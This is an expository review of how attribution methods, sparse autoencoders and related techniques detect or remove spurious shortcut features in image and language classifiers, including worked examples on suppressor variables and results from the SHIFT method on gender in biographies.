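The task was to recognise simple shapes in two artificial datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The last column covers the hardest case, heatmaps of images that lack the signal and do not belong to the class paired with it.

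| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps | Influential images | Concepts | Heatmaps, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |

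All of these are above chance. On 3dshapes, a heatmap of an unrelated, unaltered image is enough to identify a network that relies on the shortcut almost every time, although a person would see nothing odd in the heatmap. Learning the shortcut apparently also changes how a network processes images that don't contain it.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. They built two artificial explanation methods, one producing ideal heatmaps and the other pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for the ideal maps, and the other two measures also barely differed between the two methods. The second classifier reached 82.3% with the ideal maps and 51.2% with noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled, which is another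 reason not to rely on its exact values.

I don't see a real conflict between the two papers, despite their seemingly contradictory titles, because the maps can contain information that people fail to extract. The studies also tested different things. The 2022 user study gave people one classifier and no examples of what a faulty one looks like. The second classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, half of which had learned the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone had to plant that shortcut, although nobody had to describe it to the classifier. An engineer with a single knee network and an unsuspected tag can't assemble such a training set. The datasets also differ a lot, since shapes on plain backgrounds leave much less room for other variation than X-rays do.

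### Methods for an attribute the auditor can name

Several groups have since tried to get more out of explanations. Their methods differ mainly in what the auditor must supply, and only one of the five below has both a reported detection rate and false-alarm rate.

OSCAR is the most demanding method. In this December 2025 work, Achara and colleagues compare how three networks rank image regions by attribution. The auditor needs attribute labels, a balanced reference network, an attribute network and images that line up with one another. The main statistic is the partial correlation between the suspect network's ranking and the attribute network's ranking, after removing from both whatever the reference network's ranking can predict. A high value means that the suspect and attribute networks rank the same regions highly for reasons that the task doesn't explain.

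For networks trained on data in which sex almost always went with the label, the partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 on face photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays and 0.89 on brain scans. A permutation test then shuffles the regions 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least that large. These p-values are probably too small, because shuffling treats the regions as independent, while the coarse default attribution maps give neighbouring regions similar scores.

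Varying the training data gives better evidence. Achara and colleagues raised the share of images that went against the shortcut from 0.5% to 40%. The partial correlation fell below zero on faces and towards zero on chest X-rays, while worst-group accuracy rose. A linear probe read sex from the face networks about equally well throughout (AUROC 0.98 at the start and 0.97 for balanced training), so it would not have revealed the change. An auditor would want detection and false-alarm rates over a set of independently trained networks, which the paper does not give.

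The researchers also used the maps to repair networks without retraining, scaling activations down in shortcut regions and up in task regions by amounts tuned on labelled images. On faces, one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shifting the same map to the wrong places gave 21.1% on average, so the location matters. A second network improved only from 17.2% to 38.0%, and the chest X-ray networks hardly changed.

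A single map for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the comparison for each image and sort the results into eight recurring patterns. Error rates are very high for some patterns. In one group of face images, nine of the ten most typical examples were male and eight were blond, and the network got nine of the ten wrong.

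To use the groups for auditing, the researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors in every dataset. The ranking helps decide which images to inspect first, but it requires labels for both the task and the attribute, and an error may have a cause other than a shortcut.

Hiding the shortcut regions had mixed effects. On chest X-rays, masking each image's own shortcut regions narrowed one network's gap between its best and worst subgroups by 11.8 percentage points, from 41.4. On slides of lymph-node tissue, where the shortcut was the medical centre, masking the regions for each image's group widened the gap by 9.7 points and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. Staining and scanner differences affect the whole slide, so there may be no region to remove. Suppressing shortcut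 regions inside the network while amplifying task regions worked more consistently. With the group maps, it narrowed the average gap by 0.1 to 12.8 points across all ten combinations of dataset and network design.

An auditor who has names for the suspected features but no labels can use the method from Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, published in October. A vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same space, finds the 50 images that best match a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling". It then locates the matching patches and hides them. The attribution score is the drop in the classifier's output:

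$$\text{score} = M(\text{original}) - M(\text{masked})$$

The method averages this over the images and divides by the standard deviation, which lowers the score of concepts with erratic effects. It doesn't need access to the classifier's weights.

Tokas and colleagues compared their method's ranking of concepts with a reference ranking obtained by masking regions that were annotated by hand or segmented automatically. On faces, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62, against 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. On everyday scenes it was only 0.26 to 0.34, against at most 0.12 for TCAV. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the reference also comes from masking, and they address this problem with a further experiment.

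These tests use natural concepts such as eyeglasses, not planted signals, so they don't measure how often the method detects shortcuts or raises false alarms. The method would probably catch a hospital tag if "hospital tag" were on the list. It can't score concepts with no location in the image, such as lighting. Background blur would be awkward to score because hiding it means hiding the whole background.

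### Methods for a shortcut nobody has named

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that an attribution map of a test image cannot highlight a shortcut that is absent from that image, so they draw maps on the training images instead. For a given test image, their method measures whether a small training step on each training image would help or harm the test prediction, using the cosine similarity between the two images' loss gradients. It then computes how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image.

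One experiment used a sheep-or-cow task with a red square added to the training pictures of sheep but not to the test pictures. The network often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method that highlights broad regions, highlighted the sheep in one such picture, which doesn't explain the mistake. The new method picked out training pictures of sheep, and its maps highlighted the red square in them.

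The auditor doesn't have to suspect a feature in advance, but needs the training data, the network's weights and a mistake to start from. A person must also recognise the highlighted region as spurious. The main demonstration is a single example, with no detection or false-alarm rate. In a further test, the red square's pixels encouragingly became more important as more of the training images contained it. But a red square is very salient, and a fair test would include a network trained with the square on half of the sheep and half of the cows. The watermark retest suggests that such a network's maps might highlight the square too.

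Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, published in August, do report both rates. Their method is for classifiers that take an image together with text, such as an X-ray and its report. It generates an edited image and an edited text that together change the prediction, and then restores the originals separately. With $v$ for the classifier's log-odds for its original prediction, the contributions are

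$$\Phi_{\text{image}} = v(\text{image restored}) - v(\text{both edited})$$
$$\Phi_{\text{text}} = v(\text{text restored}) - v(\text{both edited})$$

and a third term covers whatever the two don't explain between them. Suppose the log-odds are 3 for the original pair, −2 with both edited, 2.5 with only the image restored and −1 with only the text restored. The image then contributes 4.5, the text 1 and the interaction −0.5, which add up to the total change of 5.

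The method compares each case's three contributions with those of a reference population and sends unusual cases to a person for review. In the main test, the researchers put a hospital marker on 6% of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, all labelled "abnormal". They also planted a corner marker in images of handwritten digits and a telltale line in the accompanying text. The table shows the share of cases that each review threshold flags.

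| Cases | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, hospital marker | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Digits, corner marker | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |

The edits also locate the marker. On the X-rays, the overlap between the edited region and the marker scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best competing method scored 0.15. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, which is direct evidence that the classifier used it.

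These results are much better than anything in the 2022 study, but they rest on very few cases. There were at most 10 X-rays in each group and 15 digits, each analysed three times. Even a true false-alarm rate of 25% would produce no false alarms in 10 X-rays about 6% of the time. A hospital that screens thousands of imaging studies would need a far more precise estimate, and screening would be slow at 45 to 71 seconds per case.

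The auditor doesn't have to name the shortcut, but the shortcut must be rare. The method judges each case by its distance to the 25th nearest reference case, and only four of the 100 reference X-ray cases contained the marker. If thirty had contained it, a marked case's 25th nearest neighbour could also have been marked, and the case could have looked normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected. The shortcut also has to change the balance between image and text. The hospital marker raised the image's average share from 19% to 78%, but if a classifier already relied mostly on the image and switched from the lungs to a tag, its profile might barely change. The hand X-ray classifiers from 2022 had no text input, and every training image in one age band had the tag, so this method would not have found it.

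## A feature unrelated to the label that the classifier needs

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Healthy people's blood pressure also rises with age, so the same reading is stronger evidence of the disease in a 30-year-old than in a 70-year-old. A good classifier will use age to adjust the reading, although age alone doesn't predict who has the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to introduce suppressors in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

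A suppressor is a feature statistically unrelated to the label that still helps prediction, because it cancels noise in another feature. Here the noise is the part of blood pressure that comes from age. Unlike a spurious feature, a suppressor does not predict the label in the training data on its own, but it is easy to mistake for one. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see a high attribution score on age and conclude that the classifier is faulty.

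### Two features and a perfect classifier

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. Let the label $Y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let $X_2$ be noise that is independent of $Y$, and let

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The classifier $\text{sign}(X_1 + X_2)$ is always right, because the sum is exactly $Y$. It gives both features a weight of 1.

Let the noise be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and take a case with $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, so $X_1 = -2$. Weight times value gives the core feature a score of −2 and the suppressor a score of 3. Anyone reading these scores would think that $X_1$ was evidence against the correct label and that the decision rested entirely on $X_2$.

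That person might then check $X_2$, find that it is unrelated to the label, and ablate it. Setting it to zero leaves $\text{sign}(Y - X_2)$. When $Y = 1$, this is right only if $X_2$ is below 1, which is half a standard deviation above the mean. This happens 69% of the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. Mean ablation gives the same result because the mean of $X_2$ is zero. Retraining without $X_2$ doesn't help either, because $\text{sign}(X_1)$ is the best classifier that uses $X_1$ alone.

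Removing $X_2$ from the classifier also makes its output depend on $X_2$. The original output equals $Y$, so it is independent of $X_2$. After ablation, the output is $Y - X_2$, which has a correlation of −0.89 with $X_2$.

This matters when the suppressor is a sensitive attribute. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker whose normal level differs between them. A classifier can use sex to subtract the normal level from the marker's value. Removing sex to make the classifier fairer will probably cause more false alarms for the sex with the higher normal level.

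Whether the classifier uses $X_2$ here depends on what we change. If we change $X_2$ in the input and leave $X_1$ alone, which is the only case ablation tests, the output changes. If we change the noise in the world, both features change and the output stays the same.

### When the features share only part of their noise

The more general example has $X_1 = Y + H_1$ and $X_2 = H_2$, where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best guess of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,X_2$, and the best classifier subtracts that guess from $X_1$. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are

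$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated. The perfect classifier above is the special case with $c = -1$ and $s_1 = s_2 = 2$.

A suppressor can also get the larger weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) uses $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, and the formula then gives $X_2$ about 2.1 times the weight of $X_1$. Looking only at the highest-scoring features therefore doesn't rule out suppressors. With these values, accuracy is 95% with both features and 84% after ablating $X_2$.

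### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property:

$$\text{the method marks } X_j \text{ as important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for finding faults in classifiers. Any method that gives a suppressor a non-zero score violates it. Wilming and colleagues derived analytically what common methods do in the correlated-noise example. The table shows some of the results, using the standard integrated gradients formula for a linear classifier.

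| Method | What it computes | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Slope of the output | $w_2$ |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted near the input | Roughly proportional to $w_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope times distance from the baseline | $w_2 (x_2 - x_2')$ |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | Average effect of revealing the feature's value | $w_2 x_2$ |
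| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after zeroing the feature | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that reaches the decision boundary | Changes $X_2$ as well as $X_1$ |

LRP and partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature, violate the property too.

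Researchers also use pixel flipping and permutation importance to check other attribution methods, usually by testing whether removing high-scoring features harms the classifier. In the perfect-classifier example, zeroing the suppressor $X_2$ raises the squared error by 4 and zeroing $X_1$ raises it by 5, so a method that gives the suppressor a high score easily passes this test. A large increase in error after ablation is therefore not evidence that a feature is spurious.

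The methods that give the suppressor zero attribution all use the data as well as the classifier. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output, which is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$ in the perfect-classifier example. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to individual predictions of non-linear classifiers.

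The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues shows the same split on slightly larger inputs. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The label affected the upper and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each method's scores separated pixels linked to the label from the rest. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, which carried only signal.

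### How often this happens

Both examples and the benchmark contain suppressors by design, and Wilming and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how large the problem is in real applications. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, offer some evidence that it is often small. They took resting brain activity from 38 electrodes in one patient, divided it at random into two conditions, and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. Linear classifiers gave misleadingly high weights to electrodes without the signal only when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and those electrodes rarely ranked in the top ten.

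That example covers only one patient and one kind of recording, but its noise was real, so it usefully complements the constructed examples. Anyone looking for shortcuts probably has most reason to worry about suppressors when core features are noisy and another input measures the same noise.

The statistical association property can also be too strict. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that features can be informative together but not separately. For example, if two independent coin flips are each recorded as +1 or −1 and the label is their product, neither flip alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. A method with the property must give both flips a score of zero, even though they are the only features that matter and neither cancels noise.

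### Describing the classifier or describing the data

Defenders of attribution can reply that the scores are meant to describe the model, not the data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats attribution as dividing a model's prediction among its features, so a score measures a feature's importance to that prediction. On that reading, the high score on $X_2$ is correct, because the classifier computes $X_1 + X_2$ and a score of zero for $X_2$ would misdescribe it.

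Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between two kinds of Shapley value depends on the purpose. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. The interventional kind is true to the model because it fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational kind fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, so it is true to the data.

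Their two experiments favour different rankings. In one, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average value, one at a time, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In the other, the activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes this disagreement as a well-known tension, and notes that scores true to the model rely on combinations of features that never occur in practice.

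I think Chen and colleagues are right that both readings are legitimate, but being true to the data in their sense does not guarantee the statistical association property. In the case with $X_1 = -2$ and $X_2 = 3$, the observational Shapley values are 0.27 for $X_1$ and 0.73 for $X_2$. The value for $X_2$ is the average of two contributions. Learning $X_2$ first leaves the expected output unchanged, a contribution of 0, and learning it after $X_1$ moves the expected output from −0.46 to 1, a contribution of 1.46.

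Martin and Haufe show how badly this can mislead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

where diabetes is 1 or 0. If 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 130 means diabetes with a probability of about 99% after 20 grams of carbohydrates, but less than 0.1% after 100 grams. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes doesn't have to. Observational Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes.

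Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, but they are unrelated until someone looks at the glucose level. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider. Martin and Haufe correct for this by calculating what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Carbohydrates then score zero, and the more accurate diagnosis is attributed to glucose. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, and each feature must mean the same thing in every example. The method therefore does not apply directly to photographs or X-rays, where the same pixel can show different things in different images.

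### Why neither reading justifies removal

A score that describes the classifier can be used to predict how the classifier will behave. If $X_2$ scores high, a broken sensor for $X_2$ will change the output, so an engineer should keep that sensor in good repair. The score doesn't show that $X_2$ is related to the label.

A score that describes the data supports conclusions about the world. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of one sensor that records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a brain function needs to know that the second sensor carries no brain signal, but a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface needs the classifier to keep using that sensor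 to subtract the heartbeat.

Either reading of the score can lead a user to remove $X_2$ by mistake. If the score describes the classifier, $X_2$ looks like a shortcut, because it scores high and has no sensible connection to the label. If the score describes the data, $X_2$ looks useless. Removing it lowers accuracy to 69% in both cases.

It is safer to combine ablation with a check of whether the feature alone is linked to the label in the training data. If the classifier relies on a feature that has no such link, the feature isn't spurious and removing it will probably do harm. If there is a link, someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether it will hold elsewhere. The check is less reliable in practice than in the examples, because small samples produce accidental links and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label. Age, for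 instance, is associated with many diseases and also shifts the normal range of many measurements, so a classifier can use it both to predict the label and to cancel noise.

A balanced set gives a more direct answer, because ablating a pure suppressor lowers accuracy there, while ablating a shortcut can raise it.

### When a suppressor stops working

A classifier that uses a suppressor can stay accurate under the kind of distribution shift that makes a shortcut fail. If $X_2$ became correlated with the label in new data, $X_1 + X_2$ would still equal $Y$. If the noise doubled, the full classifier would still be perfect, while the ablated one would drop from 69% to 60% accuracy. If the noise disappeared, $X_2$ would be zero and $X_1$ would equal $Y$, so the full classifier would still be right every time. This may partly explain why the cat-and-dog networks that Clark and colleagues trained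 on balanced watermarks also did well on clean pictures.

The classifier needs the link between the suppressor and the core feature to stay the same. Suppose that in new data $X_1 = Y - kX_2$, while the classifier still computes $X_1 + X_2$. Its output is then $Y + (1 - k)X_2$, so the noise cancels only if $k = 1$.

| $k$ in the new data | Accuracy with $X_2$ | Accuracy after ablating $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
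| 1 (as in training) | 100% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 69% | 100% |
| −1 | 60% | 69% |

Below $k = 0.5$, the classifier does better without the suppressor. Something like this could happen to the blood pressure classifier if most older people began taking drugs that keep their blood pressure down. Their readings would no longer rise with age, but the classifier would still subtract an age effect, so it would miss older patients who have the disease.

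Weight-times-value scores would not reveal the problem, because the weight on $X_2$ and the values of $X_2$ can both stay the same. Ablation on labelled new data would reveal it, but removing $X_2$ is usually not the best remedy. Refitting the classifier with $X_2$ included would give $X_2$ the weight $k$ and restore perfect accuracy in every row of the table, whereas removing $X_2$ restores it only when $k = 0$.

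## Gender and profession in short biographies

Removing a real shortcut can work very well, whereas removing a suppressor does harm. In the best-known success with a language model, Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier that tells professors from nurses. They called their method SHIFT, short for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming, and posted it in 2024 before publishing it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. The idea came from work on CLIP, a model of images and text, in which researchers interpreted attention heads and ablated the unwanted ones.

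### Male professors and female nurses

The test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the biographies come from an open archive of web pages and the gender labels come from the pronouns in the text. A classifier doesn't receive the gender label, but it can usually infer gender from "she", "his" or a first name.

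Marks and colleagues kept only the biographies of professors and nurses. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every training example right from pronouns alone. Their balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Most methods for removing a shortcut need some labelled examples that break the pattern, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT is meant for cases where there are none. This can easily happen, for instance when all the examples of one class come from one source and all the examples of the other come from another.

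The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. For each biography, the researchers averaged the activations after the model's second-to-last layer over all tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the probe on these averages without changing the language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up activations

A person who inspects high-scoring neurons often cannot tell what each one represents. One influential neuron in this task responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens with capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues could not work out whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

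The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are usually easier to read. It splits an activation vector $x$ into

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each SAE feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ of length one and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have 512 numbers, and each autoencoder has 64 times as many features, or 32,768.

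Training needs no labels. It minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\| + 0.1 \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The second term penalises activations, and this is what makes features line up with recurring patterns. Suppose that the vector (3, 4) appears whenever the text contains "she". Two features that point along the axes can reproduce it with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.7. A single feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) can do so with an activation of 5, at a penalty of only 0.5. Training therefore tends to give "she" a direction of its own.

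Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens of general text. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. On average, between 54 and 108 features were active there at a time, and they reproduced 85% to 96% of the variance. The researchers kept the error term in the calculation, so setting one feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution to the vector.

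The SAE features seem easier to interpret than neurons. Human raters gave the 30 most influential features in the biography task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

### The four steps of SHIFT

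**Attribute.** SHIFT first estimates how much worse the classifier would fit its own training labels without each feature. If $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the effect of feature $i$ is

$$\text{effect}_i = -\log C(y \mid x,\ f_i = 0) + \log C(y \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.95, and 0.60 when a "she" feature is set to zero, the feature's effect is the increase in negative log probability, 0.51 − 0.05 = 0.46. The researchers estimated these effects with a version of integrated gradients, summed them over the tokens in each biography, and averaged the sums across biographies. They kept the 67 features whose average effect was above 0.1 in either direction.

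**Inspect.** The researchers then judged by hand whether each feature was relevant to the task. They looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née", so they flagged it as irrelevant. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

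**Ablate.** They set the 55 flagged features to zero whenever the model processed a biography.

**Retrain, if necessary.** Finally, they fitted the probe again on the same male professors and female nurses, using activations from the ablated model.

Without the ablation, this retraining would not help, because the pronouns would fit the labels as well as before. With the gender features gone, the probe has to use what is left, which is mostly information about the profession. The language model had already learned that information from general text before the probe was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, which ended up using only the spurious half of its images, had no such earlier training.

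### Results on the balanced set

The table shows the results for Pythia-70M. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
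| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablation alone closed 86% of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle, and retraining closed all of it. Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters. These results show that the classifier used gender, that gender was spurious for this task, and that removing it made the classifier more accurate on new data.

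The first two columns also show where the improvement came from. For a male professor or a female nurse, an output that is right about profession is also right about gender. For the other two groups, it is right about one and wrong about the other. With profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ in percent, the average accuracies on the two kinds of group are therefore

$$\text{seen in training} = P + G - 50, \qquad \text{not seen in training} = P - G + 50$$

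The original classifier correctly labels 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After ablation, the figures are 92.5% and 84.5%. Ablation made the classifier about 7 points worse on biographies like those in the training set, as expected, because the shortcut it removed still works on them.

### Human judgement against labelled data

The two skylines use information that SHIFT does not. For the feature skyline, the researchers used the balanced set to find the 55 features, out of the same 67, that did most to make the output match gender. Choosing features by human judgement gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, and a higher worst-group accuracy, 76.0% compared with 62.9%.

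This is impressive, but less so than it sounds. Any two choices of 55 features to remove from 67 have at least 43 in common, so the comparison is about which 12 to keep. "Skyline" is also a slightly misleading name, because the rule is based only on a feature's effect on gender accuracy and could easily remove one that also helps with profession. The skyline's 62.9% doesn't fit the rest of its row either. By the formula above, the feature skyline averages 84.2% on the two groups not seen in training, so even if it got one of them completely right, its accuracy on the other would be 68.4%. Human judgement may still have done better, but it is uncertain by how much.

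The neuron skyline applies the same idea to 55 neurons, setting them to their averages instead of zero. It reached only 75.5%, even though the neurons were selected using the balanced set. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession, which is the problem sparse autoencoders are supposed to solve.

The concept bottleneck is the only other method in the table that can work without examples that break the pattern. The researchers chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's activations for each keyword. They then trained a new probe on only those 20 similarity scores. This method requires a person to list relevant concepts, whereas SHIFT requires them to recognise irrelevant features.

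### Larger models depend more on retraining

Marks and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended it to the 9-billion-parameter version in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The table gives profession accuracy on the balanced set.

| Model | Original | Ablation only | With retraining | Concept bottleneck | Oracle |
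|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

On the Gemma models, ablation alone closed only 30% and 25% of the gap. Marks and colleagues attribute the shortfall to damage from the ablation, which removed 43 of the 46 features they had found. Leftover gender information isn't the cause, since gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B fell from 81.9% to 51.5%.

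The published figures suggest that, after ablation, the Gemma-2-2B classifier predicts one of the two professions much too often. Its worst-group accuracy is 50.0%. If that group is one of the two not seen in training (male nurses and female professors), as the formula implies, accuracy on the other is about 99%. The cow detector had a similar problem after zero ablation, when its constant no longer suited the remaining features. Adjusting the threshold, or setting the features to their averages instead of zero, might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without full retraining, but the researchers don't report trying either.

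Human judgement also did worse than the feature skyline on Gemma-2-2B, with 76.0% against 80.8% on profession and 50.0% against 56.7% in the worst group. The two selections can differ by at most three features, so a few borderline decisions noticeably affected accuracy. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label features differently.

SHIFT's advantage over the concept bottleneck shrinks with model size, from 9.8 points on Pythia-70M to 1.3 points on Gemma-2-9B. On the largest model, the concept bottleneck has higher worst-group accuracy (91.5% against 90.3%).

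The attribution step can also be much simpler. Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier directly to SAE features from a single layer, ranked the features by weight and had a person flag the ones related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent reading features. Accuracy was 81.5% after ablation and 96.9% after retraining, at least as high as SHIFT's.

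### Deleting the words instead

A 2025 retest posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, examined whether this task needs sparse autoencoders at all. It used Pythia-70M and first split the 55 flagged features into two groups. Ten come from the embedding, the model's first step, which turns each token into a vector before the model combines it with other tokens. An embedding feature can therefore detect the word "she" but nothing that depends on context.

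The second part of the retest deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies instead of using SHIFT, and then trained a new probe on the male professors and female nurses. The table compares these results with the original ones.

| Repair | Layer the probe reads | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
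| Ablate the 10 embedding features | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate the other 45 features | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate all 55 features and retrain | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words, then train | 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Delete gendered words, then train | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ten word detectors account for most of the gain from ablation. Karvonen and colleagues had already reported a similar result in an appendix to their 2024 paper, where removing only the embedding features gave 86%, removing only the later-layer features gave 84%, and removing both gave 88%. The two groups are largely redundant, since removing either one gives most of the gain. This makes sense if many of the later features activate because the embedding features detected a gendered word.

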